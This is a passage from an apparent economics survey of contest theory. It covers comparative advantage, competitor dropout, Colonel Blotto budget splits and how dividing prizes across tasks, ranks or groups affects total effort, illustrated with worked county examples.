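Zhang claims in the abstract that competitors choose the task where they have a comparative advantage, rather than an absolute one, and put more effort into it, which differs from the claim about minimal marginal cost. With two counties and slack caps, Zhang's claim is right about who wins. A's chance of winning a task depends only on the ratio of its coefficient to B's, so A always has a better chance of winning the task where it has a comparative advantage.

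Effort also depends on the level of costs. If new rules double both counties' cost coefficients on growth, each county's chances and spending stay the same, but its effort falls by 29%. Under linear costs, it would fall by half.

Comparative advantage does not determine where a county works hardest either. Suppose that A's coefficient is 1 on both tasks, while B's is 1 on growth and 9 on clean air. A's comparative advantage is in clean air, where it wins 75% of the time. But its effort is 0.43 on clean air and 0.50 on growth, where the contest is even.

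If B is instead the underdog on both tasks, with a coefficient of 9 on each, and A's coefficient is 1 on growth and 4 on clean air, B has its comparative advantage in clean air. It puts 0.16 into clean air and 0.14 into growth, because the clean-air contest is closer to even. More generally, if the prizes are equal and a county's own coefficient is the same on both tasks, it works harder on the more even one. This is the task where it has a comparative advantage if it is behind on both, and the other task if it is ahead on both.

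Drugov and Ryvkin (2020), in *Hunting for the discouragement effect in contests*, draw a related distinction between two ways of modelling strength. In some models, only the competitors' relative strength matters, so effort does not change if both become equally stronger. In others, absolute strength matters too. Two of their examples use the share rule with linear costs and differ only in what strength means. Let the prize be 1 and B's unit cost be 1. If A has the same unit cost but its effort counts double in the ranking, both counties put in 0.22. If A's effort instead counts normally but costs half as much, A puts in 0.44 and B puts in 0.22. In both cases A wins two times in three and each county spends 0.22. Because A's effort differs between the cases, a researcher testing where effort goes must first decide whether a county's advantage is more effective effort or a lower cost.

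When a cap binds, the shadow price also affects the odds, so two tasks with the same ratio of coefficients can have different odds.

### When high-cost competitors drop out

With three or more competitors, linear and quadratic costs lead to very different results. Under linear costs, the share rule and slack caps, a competitor that enters a task makes effort until another unit adds just its unit cost to expected winnings. Its chance of winning is then

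P_ik = 1 − c_ik·E_i/y_i

or zero if this expression is negative. Cornes and Hartley obtain this straight-line formula for competitors who differ in how effectively they turn effort into a chance of winning. Total effort on the task is the same for everyone, so each competitor's chance falls in proportion to its own cost until it reaches zero.

When three competitors contest one prize, the one with the highest unit cost makes no effort if its cost is at least the sum of the other two's costs (Díaz-García, Paarporn and Marden, 2026, *Incentive Design in Competitive Resource Allocation*). Against two rivals with a unit cost of 1 each, a competitor with a unit cost of 1.8 wins 5% of the time, and one with a unit cost of 2 makes no effort.

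*Guiding Worker Self-Selection in Crowdsourcing Contests* (2026) extends the test to any number of competitors, stating it in terms of how much each values the prize. If they value it equally but differ in cost, the two with the lowest costs always take part. Taking the rest in order of increasing cost, each enters if its cost is below the sum of the costs of those already in, divided by one less than their number. Once one stays out, all those with higher costs do too.

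If four competitors have unit costs of 1, 1.2, 2 and 2.3, the third enters because 2 is less than 2.2, the sum of the first two costs. The fourth stays out because 2.3 is more than 2.1, half the sum of the first three. The three who enter win with chances of 52%, 43% and 5%.

A competitor with a low cost can still be excluded if many rivals have slightly lower costs. For example, eleven competitors with a unit cost of 1 are enough to exclude everyone with a unit cost of 1.1 or more.

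A county can therefore put no effort into its cheapest task. Suppose three counties, A, B and C, have linear costs, each prize is worth 1 and the caps are slack. On clean air, A's unit cost is 2 and B's and C's are 1. On growth, all three have a unit cost of 3. A puts nothing into clean air, its cheaper task, and 0.07 into growth.

If we treat the same numbers as quadratic cost coefficients, A stays in both contests, as does every competitor whose cap isn't binding. A puts 0.30 into clean air and 0.27 into growth, and wins clean air 24% of the time. Even a competitor with a coefficient of 100 wins about 1% of the time against two rivals with coefficients of 1.

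If entry has a cost, staying in is not always better than withdrawing, even when the cost of effort is quadratic. In Reichel's triathlon model, athletes choose after the swim whether to continue or withdraw. Some may withdraw even though their later costs are quadratic, because stopping gives them a higher payoff than continuing with a small chance of winning. A county that had to set up a new office before it could start work on clean air would face a similar choice.

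Competitors also stop spending equally once a third is active. Reichel's relation still applies to each competitor, but P_ik·(1 − P_ik) is no longer the same for all of them. In the quadratic version of the clean-air contest, B and C each spend 0.118 and A spends 0.090. A calculation from the relation shows that when three or more competitors are active on a task with slack caps, one with a lower coefficient works harder and spends more than one with a higher coefficient.

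### Who works harder under a noisy ranking?

So far, strength has mostly meant low cost. Under a noisy ranking, it can also mean better draws of luck or skill. Bastani and colleagues prove that two competitors with the same costs and the same prize have an equilibrium in which they work equally hard, even if one is much more skilled. Extra effort changes the result only when the two would otherwise nearly tie, and the chance of a near tie is the same for both, so they have the same reason to work.

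With three or more competitors, the answer depends on the prizes. In *Player strength and effort in contests*, Giebe and Gürtler (2024) model each competitor's performance as effort plus random skill, and give everyone the same cost function. Stronger competitors work harder when only first place earns a prize, while weaker ones work harder when everyone except the last earns the same prize.

We can see why by comparing a strong and a weak competitor who make equal efforts. If only first place wins a prize, a little more effort against the remaining rivals helps a competitor only when it is ahead of the other of the two, since otherwise it can't come first. The strong competitor is ahead more often. If every place except last wins a prize, more effort against the remaining rivals helps a competitor only when it is behind the other of the two, since otherwise it can't come last. The weak competitor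 is behind more often.

Giebe and Gürtler calculate examples in which skill follows an exponential distribution. Prizes and costs differ between rows, so efforts can be compared only within a row.

| Prizes | Efforts, from strongest to weakest |
|---|---|
| First of three wins | 0.148, 0.133, 0.107 |
| First two of three win equal prizes | 0.195, 0.308, 0.339 |
| First two of four win equal prizes | 0.180, 0.278, 0.312, 0.301 |

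In the last case, the second-weakest competitor works hardest. The strongest is fairly safe and the weakest is often too far behind.

In Zhang's model each task rewards only first place, so the first row applies. It supports the idea that, on a given task, stronger counties work harder. But "stronger" here is a demanding condition on the whole distribution of skill, and a higher average is not enough to meet it. In another of Giebe and Gürtler's examples, the competitor with the highest average skill makes an effort of 0.26, while its two rivals, whose skill varies less, each make an effort of about 0.29. Giebe and Gürtler note that if strength instead means lower cost, stronger competitors work harder in the usual models, unless a handicap offsets their advantage.

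The form of luck also affects the comparison between tasks. A eased off on clean air because, under the share rule, extra effort gains little when the rival makes almost none. Drugov and Ryvkin argue that uneven contests do not always reduce effort. In one of their examples, the difference between the two competitors' random shocks is equally likely to take any value in a fixed range, and total effort is lowest when the competitors are equally strong.

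The same kind of luck can restore Zhang's pattern. The coefficients are again 1 for both competitors on growth, and 0.25 for A and 10,000 for B on clean air. If the difference between the shocks is spread evenly from −2 to 2, each extra unit of effort on a task raises A's chance of winning it by 25 percentage points, whatever B does, as long as the gap in effort stays below 2. With prizes of 1 and no cap, A puts 0.25 into growth and 1 into clean air. A wins clean air only 75% of the time, because luck can overturn its lead. With bell-shaped shocks, a large lead would again reduce the return on effort, giving A more reason to ease off.

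## What happens when effort is a fixed budget with no other use?

In the fixed-budget model, unspent effort is worthless. Election campaigns come close to this, because a party has little use for campaign money after the vote. Kovenock and Roberson (2010), in *Conflicts with Multiple Battlefields*, call such budgets "use-it-or-lose-it". A county is in the same position if its grant for growth and clean air expires at the end of the year. Under the share rule, two rivals with such budgets divide them among the tasks in the same proportions, even if one is much better at some tasks than at others.

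### Why both rivals split their budgets the same way

Let R_A and R_B be the two budgets. In Robson's model, A's chance of winning task i is

P_iA = α_i·e_iA^r_i / (α_i·e_iA^r_i + e_iB^r_i)

where r_i is the discriminatory power on that task, which lies between 0 and 1, and α_i is A's advantage there. If r_i is 1 and α_i is 4, one unit of A's effort counts as much as four of B's. An α_i below 1 means that B has the advantage.

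Effort has no direct cost here, so at the best plan the last unit on each task adds exactly the county's shadow price to its expected winnings. The two sets of conditions, one for each county, are

r_i·y_i·P_iA·P_iB/e_iA = λ_A for every task i

r_i·y_i·P_iA·P_iB/e_iB = λ_B for every task i

The numerators are identical because any rise in A's chance is an equal fall in B's. Dividing the first condition by the second therefore removes the prize, the advantage and the discriminatory power:

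e_iB/e_iA = λ_A/λ_B

The right-hand side has no task subscript, so the ratio of B's effort to A's is the same on every task. Since each competitor's efforts add up to their budget, this ratio must be R_B/R_A. If A has 60 units and B has 40, A puts in three units of effort for every two of B's on every task.

Knowing the ratio of efforts gives us the chances of winning, and the first condition then gives the efforts. Each county spends a share w_i/Σ_j w_j of its budget on task i, where

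w_i = r_i·y_i·P_iA·P_iB

The weight w_i is large if the prize is large, if effort strongly affects the result and if the contest is close.

A competitor can put more effort than its rival into every task and still expect to win less. Suppose, in an invented example with r_i = 1, that growth carries a prize of 3 and clean air a prize of 1. County A has 60 units of effort and county B has 40, but A's effort on growth is only a quarter as effective as B's. Both counties put 71% of their budgets into growth, so A puts more effort than B into both tasks. Yet A expects to win prizes worth 1.42, while B expects 2.58.

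### Effort in proportion to the prizes

If neither county has an advantage on any task and r_i is 1 everywhere, the chances of winning are the same on every task and drop out of the weights. What remains is Friedman's rule of 1958:

e_ik = R_k·y_i/Σ_j y_j

Two firms advertising in three regions worth 50, 30 and 20 would each spend 50%, 30% and 20% of their budgets in those regions, respectively. If one firm has twice the other's budget, it expects two thirds of the sales in every region. Duffy and Matros (2015), in *Stochastic asymmetric Blotto games*, prove that dividing budgets in proportion to prize values is the only equilibrium for any number of competitors, and that each competitor expects a share of the total prize value equal to its share of the combined budgets.

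The rule also holds if leftover money has some value, although the firms may then spend less. Kovenock and Roberson work out the case in which each unspent unit is worth 1. If the prizes add up to 20 and each firm has a budget of 10, each spends only 5, divided in proportion to the prizes. With the same prizes but equal budgets of 5 or less, the firms spend everything, as they would if leftover money were worthless.

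Proportional spending depends on each prize counting separately. Duffy and Matros also consider competitors who care only about winning more than half of the total value, as in a US presidential election. Suppose two competitors with equal budgets face five tasks worth 3, 1, 1, 1 and 1. Under Friedman's rule, each spends 43% of their budget on the largest task. Competitors seeking a majority spend 64% on it, because it decides the overall result unless one side wins all four small tasks.

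### A strong task can draw less effort from both sides

With equal budgets and r_i = 1, A's chance of winning task i is α_i/(1+α_i), and the weight becomes

w_i = y_i·α_i/(1+α_i)²

This is largest when α_i is 1. For example, if growth and clean air each carry a prize of 1, and the counties are evenly matched on growth (α = 1) but A has a strong advantage on clean air (α = 4), the weights are 0.25 and 0.16. Both counties then put 61% of their budgets into growth and 39% into clean air. A wins growth half the time and clean air 80% of the time.

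A does not concentrate on clean air, its strong task, because it would gain too little there. If both counties split a budget of 1 equally, another unit of effort would add 0.50 to A's expected winnings on growth but only 0.32 on clean air. B's returns would be the same, so both counties would shift effort towards growth until the return was 0.41 on each task.

Adding a third task with the same prize, on which the counties are evenly matched, changes the shares of effort to 38% for growth, 24% for clean air and 38% for the new task. Effort on each old task falls by 38%, but A's chances of winning stay at 50% on growth and 80% on clean air because both counties cut back in the same proportion.

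The result is different if A is much poorer than B. An advantage on clean air then makes up for A's smaller budget and brings that contest closer to even. Robson shows that both counties' effort on a task rises with α_i until α_i reaches (R_B/R_A)^r_i, where each county has an even chance of winning, and falls after that. The table, calculated from the weights above, keeps growth at α = 1 and varies A's advantage on clean air. Both counties divide their budgets in the shares shown.

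| A's advantage on clean air (α) | Equal budgets: share spent on clean air | A's chance there | B has four times A's budget: share spent on clean air | A's chance there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 20% |
| 4 | 39% | 80% | 61% | 50% |
| 9 | 26% | 90% | 57% | 69% |
| 99 | 4% | 99% | 19% | 96% |

So a poor county may indeed put most of its budget into its strong task, but its richer rival does the same.

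*Approximate Equilibria in Generalized Colonel Blotto and Generalized Lottery Blotto Games* (2019) credits Robson with adding the advantage to Friedman's model, but 内山 (Uchiyama) had already done so for r = 1 in a short Japanese note, *販売力を考慮したときの広告費の最適配分* (1966). Uchiyama gives each firm a different "selling power" in each market, measured by how many shops stock the product and how much shelf space it gets. The note recommends that firms with equal budgets spend more than in proportion to a market's size where their selling power is evenly matched, and less than in proportion where it is not. Uchiyama adds that advertisers were already doing this from experience.

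Luck also affects how competitors divide their budgets. With equal budgets, the weight on a task is proportional to its discriminatory power, r. If two even tasks have equal prizes but r is 1 on growth and 1/2 on clean air, both counties put two thirds of their budgets into growth, where effort has more influence on the result.

### Why the counties do not specialise

Suppose A is four times as effective as B on growth, and B is four times as effective as A on clean air. If the prizes and budgets are equal, both weights are 0.16, so each county splits its budget equally between the two tasks. In the earlier example, with task-specific costs and caps that did not bind, counties with opposite strengths each put two thirds of their effort into the task with the lower cost for them. Zhang calls this pattern the "specialization effect", and it does not appear here.

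With task-specific costs, effort on growth costs A less than B, and effort on clean air costs A more, so the ratio of their efforts changes from task to task. With a fixed budget, a unit of effort costs a county the same on every task: the return it could have earned on another task. A's advantage on growth does not change this cost. It affects A's and B's marginal returns through the same product, P_iA·P_iB, so it gives A no reason to shift towards growth that B does not share.

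Part of the difference, however, comes from how effort is measured. In the example with α = 1 and α = 4, A spends 61% of its budget on growth and 39% on clean air. The ranking counts A's clean-air effort at four times its face value, so by that measure A achieves about two and a half times as much on clean air as on growth. The linear-cost model with slack caps gives the same division of spending for the same odds, since each rival spends y_i·P_iA·P_iB on a task. A researcher would therefore see no specialisation in either model by recording budgets, but might see it in both by recording results.

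### Tasks that both counties skip

With the chances of winning used so far, neither of two counties abandons a task, just as in the model with effort costs. Robson changes this by giving each county some standing on a task before it spends anything. With equal head starts of β_i, A's chance is

P_iA = (β_i + e_iA)/(2β_i + e_iA + e_iB)

A small effort now changes the odds only slightly, so a task may not be worth entering. With two tasks and equal budgets of R, both counties ignore task 1 if

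y_2/(R + β_2) ≥ y_1/β_1

For example, suppose each county has a budget of 10. Growth has a prize of 3 and a head start of 2, and clean air has a prize of 1 and a head start of 5. The left-hand side is 0.25 and the right-hand side is 0.20, so both counties spend everything on growth. They would spend nothing on clean air until its prize rose above 1.25.

### When the larger effort wins for certain

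As in a single contest, a predictable plan works only if luck matters enough. *Discriminatory power and pure strategy Nash equilibrium in the lottery Blotto game* shows that an equilibrium in definite efforts always exists if r is at most 1 on every task, but may not exist if r exceeds 1 on even one.

Suppose two counties, A and B, each have 12 days to spend on three tasks with equal prizes. If both spend 4 days on each task, each expects to win 1.5 prizes. A could instead give up one task and spend 6 days on each of the other two, while B keeps its equal split. Under the share rule, A would win each of those two tasks 60% of the time and expect only 1.2 prizes. With r = 3, it would win each 77% of the time and expect 1.54, so the equal split is no longer an equilibrium.

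Under exact ranking, A would win both tasks for certain. The contest is then the Colonel Blotto game, which the French mathematician Émile Borel first set out in 1921. A plan of 0, 6 and 6 days beats 4, 4 and 4 by two tasks to one, but loses by the same margin to 1, 7 and 4. Against any known plan, a county with the same budget can give up the task where its rival puts in the most days and put in slightly more than its rival on the other two. No equilibrium can therefore have both counties using definite plans, because each would have to win at least two of the three prizes.

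A similar argument covers unequal budgets. Suppose A has more days than B, but less than three times as many. If B's plan were definite, A could beat it on every task. If A's plan were definite, B could win at least one task, because at least one would get no more than a third of A's budget, which is less than B's whole budget. These results are incompatible, so at least one county must be unpredictable. If A has at least three times B's budget, it can match B's whole budget on every task and win all three, provided that ties go to A when its budget is exactly three times B's.

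Even when budgets are equal, a definite split can sometimes be an equilibrium. With two equal prizes, a side that beats its rival on one task loses the other, so neither gains by changing its split. With three tasks, *A Continuous Colonel Blotto Game* (Gross and Wagner, 1950) shows that if one prize is worth at least as much as the other two together, each side can safely put its whole budget into that task.

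### What randomised play looks like

In the example with 12 days each and three equal prizes, a county can protect itself by making its effort on each task equally likely to take any value from 0 to 8 days. The three efforts must still add up to 12. The following recipe, constructed for this example, does both:

1. Draw a number x at random between 0 and 8, and spend x days on the first task.
2. If x is below 4, spend x + 4 days on the second task and 8 − 2x on the third.
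3. If x is 4 or more, spend x − 4 days on the second task and 16 − 2x on the third.

A draw of 1 gives efforts of 1, 5 and 6 days. A draw of 3 gives 3, 7 and 2, and a draw of 6 gives 6, 2 and 4.

A rival that spends z days on a task against this recipe wins it with probability z/8, as long as z is no more than 8. The rival therefore wins 12/8, or 1.5, prizes on average however it divides its 12 days among the three tasks, provided it spends no more than 8 on any one, since extra days there are wasted. This holds even if the rival knows the recipe, as long as it does not know the draw. If both counties use the recipe, neither can do better by changing its plan.

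Many other methods of randomly dividing the budget work equally well. Gross and Wagner place a hemisphere on the circle inscribed in an equilateral triangle, pick a random point on the hemisphere and project it straight down onto the triangle. The projected point's distances from the three sides give the proportions in which to divide the budget. Weinstein's *Two Notes on the Blotto Game* gives a simpler solution, in which the possible divisions lie along a line instead of filling an area.

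Gross and Wagner's method also works for unequal prizes if no prize is worth as much as the other two together. If the prizes are 4, 3 and 2 and each side has a budget of 9, its effort is equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 8 on the first task, 0 to 6 on the second and 0 to 4 on the third. The averages are 4, 3 and 2, so Friedman's proportional rule still describes average effort, but not individual plans.

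### How exact ranking treats the weaker side

Gross and Wagner solved the two-task game for unequal budgets. According to *Move Over, Prisoner's Dilemma* (Paarporn and Marden, 2026), their solution remained the state of the art for more than fifty years, until the economist Brian Roberson extended the analysis to three or more equal tasks in 2006. In Roberson's solution, the weaker side puts no effort into some tasks, chosen at random, a strategy Kovenock and Roberson compare to guerrilla warfare.

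If A has 12 days and B has 9 for three equal prizes, A again chooses its effort on each task at random, evenly between 0 and 8 days. B skips each task with probability 1/4 and otherwise chooses its effort as A does. A expects to win 1.875 prizes and B 1.125. If B instead chose its effort on every task at random, evenly between 0 and 6 days, A could spend 4 days on each and expect to win two prizes. Skipping some tasks lets B put more effort into the others, and A cannot predict which tasks B will skip. Under Robson's head starts, by contrast, both counties skip the same task and everyone can predict which one.

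The weaker side does worse under exact ranking than under the share rule. With ten tasks and equal prizes, it can expect the following share of the total prize value:

| Weaker budget as a share of the stronger | Share rule | Exact ranking |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 50% | 50% |
| 75% | 43% | 37.5% |
| 50% | 33% | 25% |
| 25% | 20% | 12.5% |
| 10% | 9% | 0% |

In the last row, the stronger side can match the weaker side's entire budget on every task, so it takes all ten prizes if it wins ties. In the rows above, exact ranking gives the weaker side R_B/(2R_A) of the total. Paarporn and Marden note that the same formula holds for any number of tasks and any mix of prizes in the General Lotto game, a variant in which each side has to keep to its budget only on average.

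## Does splitting one prize into several raise or lower total effort?

A county with a fixed budget that has no other use spends all of it, however the province divides the prize. When effort is costly and counties choose how much to make, dividing the prize can raise or lower total effort, depending on how the province divides it. The province could reward first place on two tasks instead of one, reward second place as well as first on a single task, or sort the counties into groups and give each group its own prize. Economists call all three splitting a prize, but a result about one may not hold for the others.

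The table compares them for four equal counties under the share rule, with a total prize of 1, a cost coefficient of 1 and no effort cap. The figures follow from the conditions for a best plan derived earlier, except for the second-place row, which uses a formula from *Small, yet Beautiful* (Chowdhury and Kim, 2017).

| How the province awards the prize | Total effort, linear costs | Total effort, separate quadratic costs |
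|---|---|---|
| All of it to first place on one task | 0.75 | 1.73 |
| Half to first place on each of two tasks | 0.75 | 2.45 |
| Half to first place and half to second place on one task | 0.58 | 1.53 |
| Half to the winner of each of two pairs | 0.50 | 1.41 |

In these examples, splitting the prize over tasks raises total effort or leaves it unchanged, while splitting it over ranks or groups lowers it.

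### Splitting over tasks

An example with two equal counties shows why the cost structure matters. Both counties have a cost coefficient of 1, no cap binds, and the prizes add up to 1.

With a separate quadratic cost for each task, the earlier formula gives a total effort of √y on a task with prize y. A single prize of 1 therefore gives a total effort of 1. If the province divides that prize equally between two tasks, total effort is 0.71 on each task and 1.41 overall. If it divides the prize equally among m tasks, overall effort is √m.

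Splitting the prize does not raise the counties' costs. On one task, each county exerts 0.5 units of effort at a cost of 0.125. On two tasks, it exerts 0.354 units on each, and the two costs of 0.0625 add up to the same 0.125. The first units of effort on a new task cost very little, so a county can exert more total effort at the same cost by spreading it across both tasks. Moving just 1% of the prize to the second task raises total effort by about 9%.

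The gain from splitting the prize disappears if the same people do all the tasks. Suppose each county's cost is X²/2, where X is its total effort, so the marginal cost is X on every task. If each county makes effort e_i on task i, the marginal gain in its expected winnings is y_i/(4e_i). Setting this equal to X gives e_i = y_i/(4X). The prizes add up to 1, so summing over the tasks gives X = 1/(4X), and therefore X = 0.5. The two counties together make 1 unit of effort, however many tasks the province ranks them on.

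Splitting the prize also leaves total effort unchanged when costs are linear. If every unit of effort costs 1, each county puts y/4 into a task worth y, and the two counties' efforts add up to 0.5 across all tasks.

More generally, if the cost of effort on each task is proportional to effort raised to the power γ, dividing the prize equally over m tasks multiplies total effort by m^(1−1/γ). When γ is 3, two tasks yield 59% more effort than one. If γ is below 1, each additional unit of effort costs less than the last, and splitting the prize lowers total effort, by 16% for two tasks when γ is 0.8. A county might face such costs if it has to learn a job before it can do it efficiently.

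Zhang's effort cap of 1 limits the gain from separate quadratic costs. With m equal tasks, each county wants to exert √m/2 units of effort in total, which reaches the cap at four tasks. Splitting the same prize across a fifth task would not raise total effort.

### Does the ranking rule change the answer?

Under the share rule, an extra unit of effort raises a county's chance of winning more when both counties are making little effort, so halving the prize on a task cuts effort there by only 29%. Effort on each task falls by the same proportion under exact ranking. With separate quadratic costs, average total effort then rises from 1.89 to 2.67 when the province splits the prize equally between two tasks.

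Splitting the prize no longer raises total effort when luck is additive and evenly spread, as in the earlier example where each unit of effort adds 25 percentage points to a county's chance of winning. With separate quadratic costs, each county puts 0.25·y into a task with prize y. Splitting the prize equally between two tasks halves each county's effort per task, but there are twice as many tasks, so total effort stays at 0.5. With one quadratic cost on total effort, the split lowers the total from 0.5 to 0.25, because a unit of effort earns half as much on either task but costs the same.

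In some contests, the same effort counts toward every task, as when an athlete trains once for a whole season or a film competes for several awards. In *Optimality of Winner-Take-All Contests*, Liu and Treich (2021) compare a single prize with several smaller ones, each awarded in a statistically independent competition in which the player's same effort counts. Risk-neutral players work equally hard either way, because their chance of winning is the same in each competition and the prizes add up to the same total.

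Players who are both risk-averse and prudent work harder when one prize is split into several smaller ones. Prudence is the trait that leads people to save more when their future income is less certain. With a single prize, such players hold back because the money they spend on effort would hurt most if they lost. Splitting the prize across several independent competitions makes their total winnings more predictable. Liu and Treich show that effort is highest in the limit, as the number of competitions grows and each player's winnings approach a risk-free share of the prize.

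### Tasks with different costs

So far both counties have been equally good at both tasks. With unequal linear costs, the earlier formula for the chance of winning implies that total effort on task i is

E_i = y_i/(c_iA + c_iB)

Suppose a province awards the whole prize for growth, where a unit of effort costs county A 1 and county B 4. Total effort is 0.20. If the province moves half the prize to clean air, where a unit costs A 4 and B 1, each task attracts 0.10. Total effort is still 0.20, even though each county now has the lower cost on one task.

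If both counties have a unit cost of 1 on clean air, moving half the prize there raises total effort from 0.20 to 0.35, because B's cost is lower on the new task. Moving the whole prize there would raise total effort to 0.50. When costs are linear, total effort is the average of what each task would yield with the whole prize, weighted by each task's share of the prize, so no split can beat putting the whole prize on the task that yields the most.

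With separate quadratic costs, the split that maximizes total effort always puts some of the prize on every task. Total effort on a task is √y_i/(c_iA·c_iB)^(1/4), as before. If A's and B's coefficients on growth are 1 and 4, putting the whole prize on growth produces a total effort of 0.71. Moving half of the prize to a task with coefficients of 4 and 1 raises the total to 1.00, although effort on growth falls to 0.50. This 41% rise is the same as for two equal counties, so none of it comes from the counties' opposite strengths.

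If both coefficients on the new task are 1, the best division puts a third of the prize on growth and two thirds on the new task. This division yields 1.22, compared with 1.00 for putting the whole prize on the new task.

### Splitting over ranks

In 1902 Francis Galton asked how an organiser should divide £100 between the first and second prizes in a competition. He proposed a ratio of three to one but did not state the organiser's goal. *The Optimal Allocation of Prizes in Contests* (Moldovanu and Sela, 2001) answers the question for an organiser who wants the largest expected total effort from a fixed sum of prize money.

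In the model, at least three contestants compete on one task under exact ranking. Each knows its own cost of effort but knows only the distribution from which its rivals' costs come. With only two contestants, the question would be uninteresting because the loser would receive the second prize anyway. Only the gap between the prizes would affect effort, and a second prize would just narrow that gap.

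If costs are linear or concave, the organiser should give the whole sum to first place, whatever the distribution of ability. If costs are convex, two or more prizes may be better.

A larger first prize makes everyone work harder, especially the ablest contestants, who are the most likely to win it. A second prize makes contestants of middling or low ability work harder because second place is within their reach, but the ablest ease off because they lose less by missing first place. Moldovanu and Sela prove that, under linear costs, the ablest contestants' drop in effort outweighs the others' increase.

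Convex costs reduce the effort lost among the ablest contestants when a prize is split. These contestants make the most effort, so their marginal cost is highest, and a smaller reward leads them to cut relatively little. Weaker contestants make less effort, so they can add more at low marginal cost. Concave costs have the opposite effect, which strengthens the case for a single prize.

Moldovanu and Sela give an example with three contestants whose cost coefficients, c, are equally likely to take any value between 0.5 and 1. Effort x costs c·x if costs are linear and c·x² if they are quadratic. With quadratic costs, they calculate that the best division is about 0.63 for first place and 0.37 for second. Putting numbers into their formulas gives the efforts below.

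| Costs and prizes | Effort of the ablest contestant (c = 0.5) | Effort of a weaker contestant (c = 0.8) | Average effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, one prize of 1 | 1.55 | 0.19 | 0.45 |
| Linear, prizes of 0.63 and 0.37 | 0.86 | 0.31 | 0.40 |
| Quadratic, one prize of 1 | 1.24 | 0.43 | 0.57 |
| Quadratic, prizes of 0.63 and 0.37 | 0.93 | 0.56 | 0.60 |

The second prize raises the weaker contestant's effort by about 0.12 under either cost function. It lowers the ablest contestant's effort by about 0.7 under linear costs but only 0.3 under quadratic costs. Even so, the best division of the prize raises average effort by only about 4%.

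A second prize works by encouraging weaker contestants, but it can be useful even when the organiser could keep them out with an entry fee. In the quadratic example, Moldovanu and Sela find that an entry fee only reduces effort in a single-prize contest, and awarding two prizes without a fee is still better.

### How the number of contestants and their abilities matter

Mengxi Zhang (2024), in *Optimal contests with incomplete information and convex effort costs*, finds when first place should receive everything. (Yuanhao Zhang wrote the county model.) A larger expected reward for contestants of a given ability makes them work harder, but it also lets abler contestants ease off and settle for the same reward. Giving everything to the winner is best if and only if the net gain from extra reward never falls as ability rises.

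In an example with quadratic costs, contestants differ in how much they value the prize, which has the same effect as a difference in costs, and their valuations are spread evenly between 0 and 1. A single prize is best with up to four contestants, and several prizes are better with five or more. In Moldovanu and Sela's example, where abilities were much closer together, two prizes were already better with three contestants. This fits another of Mengxi Zhang's findings, that the best intensity of competition rises as abilities become more spread out. Whatever the distribution, a single prize stops being best once there are enough contestants, as long as costs are convex and the first unit of effort costs almost nothing.

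The results change if contestants are equally able and know it. If prizes strictly follow the order of effort, they compete until their expected costs equal the prize money, so their expected payoff is zero. When costs are linear, total effort is the same for every division of the prize money that gives last place nothing. When costs are convex, the same total cost produces more effort if effort varies less, which favours equal prizes for everyone except last place. Such results led the economist Dana Sisak to conjecture that several prizes might be best even with linear costs if ability could take only a few values.

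Baranski and Goel (2025), in *The effect of competition in contests*, show that the conjecture fails when contestants draw their abilities independently from the same distribution. Under linear or concave costs, any uncertainty about ability makes a single prize best.

More unequal prizes do not always produce more effort. Goel (2022), in *Optimal grading contests*, finds that, with linear costs, raising a prize between first and last place increases average effort if most contestants have high costs and reduces it if most have low costs. Adding money to the first prize always has the largest effect. The effect of intermediate prizes matters for school grades, for example, where a teacher may be unable to make the top grade more valuable.

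### Luck and risk aversion

When equal contestants make equal efforts, luck alone decides their ranks. A little more effort changes a contestant's rank only if a rival's result is just ahead, so a prize for a given rank raises effort most when results near that rank are close together.

*Tournament Rewards and Heavy Tails* (Drugov and Ryvkin, 2018) applies this reasoning to risk-neutral contestants who are ranked by effort plus a random shock. If the shocks have light tails, as normal and Gumbel shocks do, a single prize is best. If they follow a power law, the winner is often far ahead, so a little more effort is unlikely to change who comes first. It is then best to give equal prizes to everyone except the last. Sales of books and other creative products often follow a power law.

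The share rule corresponds to Gumbel shocks, so total effort is highest with a single prize. With four equal counties and linear costs, each unit of prize money adds 0.75 to total effort if it goes to first place and 0.42 if it goes to second, but reduces total effort by 0.08 if it goes to third.

Moldovanu and Sela conjectured that several prizes are best if contestants are risk-averse enough. Drugov and Ryvkin (2021), in *Optimal prizes in tournaments under nonseparable preferences*, confirm that risk aversion favours sharing the prize money if the value of money does not depend on effort. Even then, a single prize is best for any degree of risk aversion if each contestant's shock is uniformly distributed. If the value of money does depend on effort, greater risk aversion can favour either more or less sharing.

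In *Multi-prize contests with risk-averse players*, Fu, Wang and Wu (2021) find that when a contest selects several winners under the share rule, the effect of splitting the prize on total effort depends on the players' prudence as well as their risk aversion. Liu and Treich show that a consolation prize for every loser always lowers the effort of risk-neutral players but may raise the effort of players who are both risk-averse and prudent.

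Contestants can sometimes also choose how much risk to take, as a firm does when it picks a safe or a speculative research project. *Choosing Your Own Luck* (Kim, Krishna and Ryvkin, 2023) finds that when they can, a single prize for the best performer is the best design, whatever the shape of the cost function.

### Splitting over groups

With linear costs, sorting the four equal counties into two pairs, with each pair competing for half the prize, lowers total effort from 0.75 to 0.50. If all four instead compete together for two prizes, each worth half the original, with one for first place and one for second, total effort is 0.58. Dividing the prize therefore accounts for 0.17 of the fall, and separating the counties accounts for the other 0.08.

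Fu and Lu (2009), in *The beauty of bigness*, compare holding one grand contest with dividing its contestants and prizes among smaller contests. Each contestant can win at most one prize. If the contestants are identical and the ranking technology meets a mild condition, the grand contest produces more effort than any set of smaller contests.

An earlier version of the paper, *The beauty of "bigness" in contest design* (2006), describes the result as a return to scale, meaning that total effort more than doubles when the numbers of contestants and prizes both double. In the example, two contestants competing for a prize of one half make 0.25 units of effort in total, while four contestants competing in one contest for two such prizes make 0.58.

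The result depends on how the organiser picks the winners. Fu and Lu assume successive draws, in which the share rule decides who receives the first prize, the winner leaves, and the rule applies again to the efforts of those who remain. A county's effort therefore helps it in the first draw and, if it loses, in the second. This procedure gives the same chances as ranking the counties by effort multiplied by luck, with the Gumbel shocks described earlier, so it suits a provincial league table.

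Chowdhury and Kim replace successive draws with a procedure that the economist S. Keith Berry proposed in 1993, which selects all the winners at once. Each possible set of winners has a chance proportional to the sum of its members' efforts. With four counties and two prizes, there are six possible pairs of winners. If county A makes 2 units of effort and the others make 1 each, the three pairs that include A have a total effort of 3 each, and the other three pairs have 2 each. A therefore has a 9 in 15, or 60%, chance of winning a prize. Its chance would be the same if effort decided the first prize and the province gave the second to one of the remaining counties at random.

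Chowdhury and Kim also consider an organiser who eliminates losers one at a time, with contestants who make less effort more likely to be removed. For two equal prizes, this gives the same 60%.

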